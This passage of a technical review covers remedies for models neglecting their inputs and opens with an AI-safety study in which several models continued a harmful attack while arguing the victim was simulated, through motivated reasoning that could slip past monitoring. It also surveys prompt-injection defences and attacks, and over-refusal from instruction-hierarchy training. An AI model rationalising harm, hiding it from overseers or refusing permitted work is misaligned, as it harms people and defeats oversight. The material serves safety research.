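Five other models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the original attack in situations where, if asked, they said it would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When the models were asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap. Opus 5.5 never continued the attack, but it also suspected more often that it was in an alignment test, which makes its result hard to interpret.

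### Whether actions depend on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it for signs of a mistake or a harmful plan. The reasoning is part of the prefix when the model answers, but it explains the answer only if the answer depends on it.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its stated reasoning by cutting the reasoning short, or by inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there. If the answer stayed the same, it probably didn't depend on the part that was removed or changed. The results differed greatly between tasks, and on most tasks the answers of larger models depended less on the reasoning. A likely reason is that a model that can answer a question immediately doesn't need the steps it writes down. When the answer stays the same after an inserted mistake, the result is harder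 to interpret, because the model may have ignored the reasoning or noticed the mistake and corrected it.

The AISI investigation provides a similar test for actions. Mythos 5 often justified its attack by stating that the maintainer was simulated. If the attacks had depended on that belief, correcting it should have reduced them, but the 16 clarifications didn't. This is weaker evidence than directly editing the reasoning would give, because the model sometimes reached the false conclusion again after reading the clarifications.

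The justifications were poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation in 90 percent of its responses, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's preferred course of action influences its conclusions.

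Reasoning of this kind can mislead an overseer by leaving out the harm. When models continued the attack, their reasoning mentioned possible harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model. The reasoning can also mislead by mentioning the harm and then explaining it away. Anthropic found the same bias in separate incidents, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In one of them, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the reasoning made the actions appear acceptable.

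Stated reasoning can therefore fail as an oversight signal for different reasons. On easy questions, the answer may not depend on the reasoning because the reasoning is redundant, much like an unused latent code. In the attack, a competing aim explains the failure better. When a mistake is inserted into the reasoning, the model may keep some of its answers because it distrusts the mistake, but that distrust is a sign that it is reading its reasoning critically.

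### Turning internal activity into text

Another way to check a model is to translate its internal activations into words. A second language model, the verbaliser, receives activations from the target model and answers a question about them. Suppose the target has read "United States" and the question asks for the country's currency. If the verbaliser answers "dollar", the answer may reflect information about the currency in the target's activations, or the verbaliser may have identified only the country from them and supplied the currency from what it learned in its own training.

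*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on six kinds of fact. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single token into the verbaliser without training it further. LIT inserts the activations of the whole text and trains the verbaliser to answer questions about them. The control was the same kind of language model, given the original text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers when the target and the verbaliser were based on the same model.

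| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text without activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 64 | 64 |
| Ministral 8B | 27 | 61 | 68 |

Neither method beat the control on average, so a high score on these questions doesn't show that a verbaliser has revealed anything about the target beyond its input text. Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it. The researchers inserted the activation at each layer in turn and counted a question as correct if any output contained the answer.

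The activations still had an effect, because the verbaliser received them in place of the text. To find out what they conveyed, Millicent Li and colleagues trained another network to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model. This model answered 82 percent of questions about currencies correctly, compared with LIT's 79 percent. It also matched or exceeded LIT on three of the other five subjects, but did worse on athletes' sports and playing positions. A verbaliser could therefore answer most of these questions by recovering the text and using its own knowledge.

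A further test used verbalisers that knew facts the target didn't. Their descriptions often contained the verbalisers' own knowledge instead of showing that the target lacked it. Such cases are equivalent to knowledge conflicts in tests of retrieved documents.

The failure is a partial collapse in which the verbaliser uses the part of the activations that identifies the text but may ignore the part that reflects the target's knowledge. Training could easily produce this when the target and the verbaliser are copies of one model, because the target's knowledge then adds almost nothing to the verbaliser's own. If the information argument is right, training on pairs of models with different knowledge would reward the verbaliser for using the second part too. Competing aims and distrust explain less here, because the verbaliser has no task that conflicts with describing the target and no evidence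 that the activations are unreliable.

### Reward models with a code for each user

Posterior collapse in the literal sense can also affect oversight. Developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model. An ordinary reward model gives each response one score for everyone, so it tends to favour the majority when people disagree. Poddar and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024). An encoder reads several of a user's choices and infers a latent code z, and the reward model predicts that the user will prefer response A to response B with probability

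σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z))

Here r is the score and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Training maximises an ELBO with weight β on the KL term. After a new user answers a few comparisons, the language model adapts to the code inferred from the answers.

*Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) found that these codes can collapse. The codes separated two types of user in a simple dataset about pets, but in more varied data, where users valued different qualities such as honesty or helpfulness, the codes for all types merged into one cluster.

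Another test of the encoder reversed every choice a user had made to create an imaginary user with opposite preferences. With Llama 3.2 3B, the encoder's means for the real and imaginary users had opposite signs. With the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the encoder's output was the same for both users, so it contained no information about their preferences. This fits the idea that stronger decoders are more prone to collapse, but the test compares only two models, and they differ in more than size.

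Kim and Kim suggest that the reward model can predict choices well enough from the prompt and responses alone, but the code can still improve predictions where users disagree. If half of the users prefer A and half prefer B, a model without a code has an average loss of at least 0.69 nats on that comparison. The reward model also has no prefix of the user's earlier choices, so it can only infer the type of user from the code.

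The objective can still favour collapse, because Kim and Kim's formulation averages the prediction loss over a user's comparisons but counts the penalty on the code in full. Suppose two equally common types of user make opposite choices in a fraction f of the comparisons and agree on the rest. A code with a rate of R nats can reduce the loss by at most R on each disputed comparison, so it lowers the average loss by at most f · R, while adding a penalty of β · R. If the users disagree on a fifth of the comparisons, ignoring the code is the best solution whenever β is above 0.2. If the losses were summed instead, using the code could lower the objective. With 20 comparisons per user, four would be disputed, and a code that identified the type of user would reduce the summed loss by 2.77 nats and add a penalty of 0.69 at β = 1.

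Kim and Kim also point to noisy and sparse feedback, which makes the code unreliable and can train the reward model to ignore it. Bowman and colleagues made a similar argument about text. Collapse therefore explains the failure of these reward models better than competing aims or distrust, though the collapse may come from the objective, the course of training or both.

Their remedy uses the imaginary users during training. It adds a penalty that is lowest when a user and the reversed copy have opposite means and matching variances:

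½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the encoder's mean and log-variance for the real user, μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the reversed copy, and η sets the balance between the two parts. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Two further changes let the code have a more complex distribution and make its influence on the score depend on how clear the user's preferences are. Kim and Kim report less collapse and better predictions of users' choices.

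The penalty and the reversal test both concern the encoder, so neither shows whether the reward model uses the code. Swapping the codes of two users who disagree about a pair of responses could show this.

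## Trials of the remedies in language models

Kim and Kim's reward model has a latent code with a KL penalty, so annealing and free bits would apply to it unchanged. A prompt or a retrieved document has no such penalty, so remedies that reduced the penalty on a code don't apply, but those that shortened the code's path to the output or withheld part of the prefix could still work. Many of the closest trials concern the ranking of instructions, including resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides commands in outside text such as a web page or email.

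### KL annealing and the order of training

Annealing suspends the penalty on the code until the decoder has started to use it. Annealing isn't needed for a prompt, but the order of training may still matter. A model may keep using an input if it learns to use it before it learns to predict without it.

The robot experiments fit this idea, since OpenVLA kept following commands after Xie and Alanwar made them redundant. The results from instruction tuning are less encouraging, because the early rise in reliance on documents that Goyal and colleagues observed didn't last. It might therefore be better to put the examples that need their context late in training. Goyal and colleagues removed redundant examples instead of reordering them, so their results don't test whether later placement helps.

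*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* compares training orders most directly. Introducing the examples in stages nearly tripled the effect of safety training on later tokens. Guo and colleagues trained a model on IH-Challenge, OpenAI's dataset of conflicting instructions. At each training step, a second model wrote a message meant to make the first one break a higher-ranking rule, testing each draft on the current version of the model and revising it, so the attacks got harder as the model improved. Robustness against human attackers rose from 63.8 to 88.2 percent. This is the result of the whole method, and the order from easier to harder attacks may have contributed little.

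Preference training also has a KL term, but it penalises any departure from the original model, not the information in an input. If the original model neglects an input, this term slows the change. Liao varies its weight over the turns of a conversation. For a turn d turns ago, the weight is

β₀ · [a + (1 − a) · exp(−d / τ)]

where β₀ is the full weight, a sets a minimum and τ determines how fast the weight falls. With a = 0.2 and τ = 8, the weight eight turns back is about half the full weight. The method shortens τ when the user's latest message resembles an earlier one, because a correction often repeats the words of the statement it replaces. But a user who simply repeats a request also produces similar messages, and in that case the model has nothing to discard.

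Annealing therefore carries over to language models as a choice about the order of training data. The evidence is limited, and the results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that the order matters less than which behavior the data continue to reinforce.

### Free bits and rewards for dependence

Free bits removes a penalty, but a prompt has no such penalty, so the equivalent remedy for prompts has to add a reward for depending on the input.

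Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, trained models to follow written principles this way, without human ratings or example answers. Their method, SAMI, has a language model write principles and their opposites, such as "be concise" and "be long-winded". The model in training answers the same query x under several sets of principles c₁ to c_K. For the answer yⱼ written under cⱼ, one part of the objective is

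log [ p(yⱼ | x, cⱼ) / ((1/K) · Σₖ p(yⱼ | x, cₖ)) ]

Suppose a summary has a probability of 0.02 under "be concise" and 0.005 under the opposite principle. The average is 0.0125, so the term equals log(0.02/0.0125) = log 1.6 = 0.47 nats. Making the summary less likely under the opposite principle raises the term towards its maximum, log 2 = 0.69 nats. A second part of the objective compares different answers under the same principles.

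Mistral 7B, a base model without instruction tuning, needed only six steps of this training, with 128 examples per step. GPT-4 judged which of two answers followed the principles better, and preferred the trained model's answers over the base model's for 66 percent of requests for help and 77 percent of potentially harmful requests. The trained model also slightly outperformed the official instruction-tuned version on these dialogues, but not on summaries, where it won 44 to 47 percent of comparisons.

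The effect extended to principles outside the training set. Fränken and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on fifteen principles for summaries, including one about talking like a pirate, and tested it on five others. The trained model beat the base model in 63 percent of comparisons on the new principles and 60 percent on the training principles.

The objective rewards any dependence on the principles, even a useless one, so a model could raise it by starting every concise summary with one meaningless word and every long one with another. Fränken and colleagues report that too much training can produce "gibberish", which they avoided by training for only a few steps. They also found a bias towards longer answers, and note that the base model must already connect the principles to suitable behaviour, at least weakly. Requiring a minimum rate has a similar weakness.

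Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, put the same idea into preference pairs. Suppose a user who has a doctorate in mathematics asks for an explanation of random variables. The preferred response is what the model writes when it sees this background. The rejected response is what it writes with no background, or with that of a seventh-grader. DPO then trains the model to favour the first response. In theory, its reward is

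log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x)

where c is the user's background and both probabilities come from the original model. A response that would suit anyone gets a reward of about zero.

The table gives win rates against reference responses, judged by larger language models and averaged over three datasets. Prompting shows the untrained model the user's background. Imitation trains the model on its own responses without rejected ones.

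| Model | Prompting | Imitation | SAMI | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.6 | 77.5 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.4 | 84.4 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 47.3 | 45.1 | 66.1 | 71.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.9 | 61.1 | 70.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0 | 69.6 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

Imitation helped much less than preference pairs, so most of the gain comes from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses. The gain also depends on how the two responses differ. Rejected responses made of random characters worked less well, as did responses to a different question from a different user. For personal advice, pairs that differed only in the user's background worked best.

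All three Qwen models ended near 71 percent, and the largest gained little. The 7B model may already have used the background well, or it may have been able to improve further but not through this method. A combination of reinforcement learning, a judge's score and a mutual information reward brought it to 76.3 percent. Nam and colleagues also trained Llama 3.3 70B, whose responses won 54 to 62 percent of comparisons with ordinary prompting, depending on the judge. The figures for preference pairs are slightly inflated because they come from whichever way of choosing rejected responses worked best in each case.

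Computing the reward from the model in training, instead of the original model, can hurt performance. Trained with that reward alone, Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell to 36.3 percent, well below its score with plain prompting. Nam and colleagues suspect that a model trained this way can change its own probabilities to increase the measured information without giving better responses.

The idea behind free bits carries over to language models in objectives that act directly on the decoder, which free bits itself never did. However, win rates are only indirect evidence that the decoder uses its conditioning input. A test that swaps in another user's background would show this more clearly.

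### Skip connections and labels for the source

Skip connections gave a latent code a short path to every layer of the decoder. A Transformer's attention already lets each layer draw on the whole prompt, but the model may have little information about where a piece of text came from. In most chat models, only the chat template's special tokens provide this information. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that this signal probably fades over long texts and that attackers can imitate the tokens.

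One remedy labels every token as coming from the system, the user, outside data or the model's own output. The model normally turns each token into a vector before the first layer, and this method adds a second learned vector for the token's source. With Llama 2 13B and ordinary training data, the labels raised average resistance to four simple injection attacks from 50.6 percent with special tokens alone to 66.4 percent. When the training data included attacks, both versions resisted more than 99 percent of familiar ones. But when the researchers placed the malicious text at both the beginning and the end of a document, instead of only at the end, resistance fell to 82.9 percent with special tokens and 90.3 percent with labels.

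Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, add such a label at every layer. If x is a token's internal state on entering layer j, and k is its rank, the layer receives

x + sⱼ(k)

where sⱼ(k) is a learned vector for that rank and layer. This adds about 0.4 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model.

They tested it with an attack that uses the model's gradients to search for a string of 100 tokens that makes the model print "hacked!". The table gives the attack's success rate in percent. The search lasted 50 steps for models trained by imitation and 200 for those trained with DPO, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

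| Model | Training | Special tokens | Labels at the input | Labels at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Imitation | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | DPO | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Imitation | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | DPO | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Imitation | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Labels at every layer did best in all six rows, with attack success rates 1.4 to 9.3 times lower than the next best method. Labels at the input were less reliable and did worse than special tokens in the smallest model. Signal strength also matters. Qwen's internal states are much larger than Llama's, so the label vectors initially had too little effect on them. Kariyappa and Suh had to start with vectors five times as large.

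Most losses in general ability were small, although Llama 3.1 8B lost 4.2 percent on a test of response quality after imitation training. The tests cover only single exchanges. Labels at the input made two of three models slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. A high resistance score can also be misleading. Wu and colleagues found that the model that was worst at following instructions was the best at keeping its system prompt secret, partly because its attempts to reveal the prompt often produced only a fragment.

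The version of skip connections tried in language models adds a path that carries a label for an input's source instead of its content. These labels can help a model that reads two instructions and follows the wrong one, but there is no reason to expect them to help a model that neglects the content of a document. They also depend on training that gives them something to distinguish, just as skip connections did little for Dieng and colleagues' text model while its latent code carried almost no information.

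### Word dropout and a damaged prefix

Word dropout works on redundancy, which affects a prompt as much as a code. In the earlier example of the formal or informal letter, the instruction provides 0.53 bits about the first word but only 0.12 about the third. If training hides all the earlier words in 30 percent of cases, the average for the third word rises to

0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.53 = 0.24 bits

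For the twentieth word, it rises from almost nothing to about 0.16 bits. Every position now provides a reason to learn the instruction.

The most closely related trials support these remedies, but only on narrow tasks. Hiding the prefix helped GPT-2 Large find paths in graphs, and putting random words in the prefix made Voita and colleagues' translation models rely more on the source sentence.

For latent codes, the benefit of word dropout could disappear once the dropped words were restored, as it did in Pelsmaeker and Aziz's test of annealed word dropout. Using a prompt carries no penalty, so the objective doesn't push the model to ignore it again. But training on complete prefixes would also do little to keep the model using the prompt, and redundant examples could weaken that use, as they did in instruction tuning.

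In training a chat model on damaged text, hiding random words mostly teaches the model to guess missing grammar. It would probably be more useful to replace the start of an answer with text that breaks the instruction and train the model to recover, since ordinary training data contain few such cases.

Word dropout carries over with its mechanism intact, though it needs trials on general-purpose chat models.

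### Weaker decoders

Limiting how much of its own output a decoder can see also forces it to rely on the input, and this worked well for images. But people usually want a language model to draw on what it has already written, even though this ability is what lets it ignore the input. A chatbot that could see only its last few words would have to rely on the prompt constantly, but it could not write a coherent argument.

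Yihan Wang and colleagues tried a milder version. While their instruction-tuned Llama 2 models wrote an answer, the researchers multiplied the attention on everything except the user's text, including the chat markers and the model's own partly written answer, by a factor below 1. They then rescaled all the attention weights to sum to 1. If the user's text has 40 percent of the attention, a factor of 0.5 raises this to 57 percent.

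On the 13-billion-parameter model, this method slightly improved recall of the hidden sentence, and the score on a dialogue test that mostly requires finding the right sentence rose from 18.6 to 19.0. But the score on questions that require counting, sorting or arithmetic with facts from a passage fell from 46.2 to 45.8. The 7-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern with smaller changes. The improvement in recall is slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the best of six factors on that same test. The method also can't be used with some of the fast attention software that makes long prompts practical.

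Using a smaller model does not solve the problem either, because it may also interpret the input less accurately, as in Glossop and colleagues' robot experiments. Weakening the decoder is therefore not a general remedy in language models, though it may suit narrow uses such as copying a sentence from a document.

### Data in which only the input determines the answer

A dataset can make an input necessary without hiding anything from the model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) gives a clean example for the ranking of instructions. Each training case contains two instructions, each asking the model to process the other. For instance, the system message might tell the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The correct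 response puts the user's words inside tags without obeying them.

The dataset pairs each instruction with every other, in both orders. Swapping the two instructions changes the correct response, so the model can tell which one to follow only from their positions, not from their wording. A short program carries out each instruction, so the correct and incorrect responses are exact.

Sizhe Chen and colleagues made 9,544 such pairs and trained Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 12B on them with DPO. They measured conflict resistance, which is performance with a conflicting instruction divided by performance without one. Averaged over four benchmarks, resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen and 19.4 for Gemma. The benchmarks included six languages, access rules and commands hidden in tool results, none of which resemble the training cases. In one test, Qwen had to translate a French text containing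 a biology question into Korean. The original model answered the question, but the trained model translated it.

Adding these examples to conflicts from NVIDIA's HieraSuite, a more realistic dataset, raised resistance by 18.0 and 10.5 points over training on HieraSuite alone. Average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison. However, some resistance scores exceeded 100 percent, which means the model did better with a conflict than without one. Sizhe Chen and colleagues call this over-defence and recommend mixing in cases without a conflict. They did not test attacks designed specifically against the trained models.

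Training on conflicting instructions can also teach models to refuse too often. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes how a model can earn high rewards by refusing everything that looks suspicious. For example, if every password in the training data is secret, refusing whenever the word appears works perfectly. IH-Challenge therefore includes cases in which the system message says a password is not confidential, and it counts refusing to give the password as a failure. On cases of this type, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 0.79 to 1.00 after training, while on a similar test from another source it fell from 0.91 to 0.90.

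The same training raised average resistance to conflicting instructions across 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6 to 0.7 percent. Scores in science and mathematics barely changed. However, the model's win rate in ordinary chat against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71 to 66 percent, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

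An independent test found weaker results for earlier instruction-ranking training. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reported that GPT-4o mini, which had received this training, was still vulnerable to most injected commands on two benchmarks.

Counterfactual documents have so far worked less well than conflicting instructions, producing only narrow benefits in the trial by Goyal and colleagues. One possible reason is that training on a false document teaches the model both to read the document and to believe it over what the model correctly knows. The conflicting instructions used by Sizhe Chen and colleagues contain no false facts. Documents about invented people or companies would have the same advantage, because the model could answer only by reading them and would have no correct memory to unlearn.

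Dataset builders adapt the principle behind a limited decoder by withholding information from the rest of the context rather than from the network. This remedy has the best evidence of any, because a change in the data caused large improvements on unfamiliar tasks. Xing and colleagues' robot experiments also support it.

### Decoding that amplifies an input

Developers can also leave the model's weights alone and change how it chooses each token. Context-aware decoding computes the next-token probabilities twice, once with the input c and once without it. It then chooses tokens with probability proportional to

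p(y | c, prefix) · [p(y | c, prefix) / p(y | prefix)]^α

The ratio is above 1 for tokens that the input makes more likely, and α, which is at least zero, sets how strongly to amplify it. Classifier-free guidance, a method from image generation, uses the equivalent formula

log p(y | prefix) + γ · [log p(y | c, prefix) − log p(y | prefix)]

with γ = 1 + α. At γ = 1 the model behaves normally.

Suppose a document contains one answer, the model learned a different one in training, and these are the only two possible tokens. The table shows the effect of setting α to 1.

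| Token | Without document | With document | Before rescaling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document's answer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Remembered answer | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.67 = 0.4 | 0.2 |

The document had raised its answer from 10 to 40 percent, which wasn't enough. Amplification raises it to 80 percent.

If the model ignores the document completely, both sets of probabilities are equal and the formula changes nothing. Amplification therefore helps when an input has some effect but is outweighed, but it cannot restore an input the model never learned to use. It also acts mainly where the input is informative, so it would strengthen a request for French at the first word but hardly at all after three French sentences.

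The preference pairs of Nam and colleagues are closely related to the formula, because their theoretical reward is the logarithm of its ratio, taken over a whole response. The best model under that reward and a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each response's original probability by the ratio to the power 1/β. This is the same formula with α = 1/β, applied to complete responses instead of single tokens. Their results are therefore indirect evidence that moderate amplification can help, although limited training may not reach this optimum.

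Strong amplification can harm fluency. Suppose the document raises an odd word's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers a suitable word's from 0.999 to 0.99. At α = 2, amplification multiplies the odd word's 0.01 by 100 before rescaling, which makes it slightly more likely than the suitable word. Small errors in a model's estimates of rare words can therefore become visible mistakes. Computing two predictions for every token also roughly doubles the computation.

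The formula amplifies an input regardless of whether it is true or who wrote it. Suppose a web page contains a malicious command, and the probability that the model begins to obey it is 0.001 without the page and 0.2 with it. Amplifying the page at α = 1 raises the probability to 0.98. A developer could amplify the system message instead, but would first have to decide which inputs should be amplified.

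Even when documents aren't written to mislead, relying on them more doesn't always help. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the passage in the prompt made models depend on it more, as did asking them to explain their answers. This improved performance on tasks that had to be answered from the passage and worsened it on those that required the model's own knowledge. Setting α between −1 and 0 would reduce a passage's influence, but the formula doesn't specify when to do this. Training can in principle teach a model to judge when to follow an input, whereas a fixed α applies to every case.

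### Which remedies carry over

| Remedy | Mechanism for an observed input | Nearest evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL annealing | A model may keep using an input it learned to use early | Staged safety training had more effect on later tokens, but reliance on documents faded during instruction tuning | Carries over in changed form; weak evidence |
| Free bits | The objective rewards dependence on the input | Fränken and colleagues won 66 to 77 percent of dialogue comparisons; Nam and colleagues found large gains in small models and small gains at 7B | Carries over in changed form |
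| Skip connections | Every layer receives a label for the text's source | Kariyappa and Suh cut the success of a strong attack by a factor of 1.4 to 9.3 | Carries over in changed form, for priority between sources |
| Word dropout | A hidden or damaged prefix no longer supplies the answer | GPT-2 Large solved 99.0 percent of five-arm graphs; noise raised the source's share in translation | Carries over; evidence from narrow tasks |
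| Weakened decoder | Less attention to other text leaves more for the input | Yihan Wang and colleagues improved retrieval slightly and worsened harder reading tasks | Does not carry over as a general remedy |
| Data that make the input necessary | Nothing else in the context determines the answer | Sizhe Chen and colleagues raised conflict resistance by 34.3 and 19.4 points | Carries over in changed form; strongest evidence |
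| Amplified decoding | Contrasting two predictions strengthens an existing effect | The formula, and indirectly the preference pairs of Nam and colleagues | No counterpart among the old remedies; cannot restore an input the model ignores |
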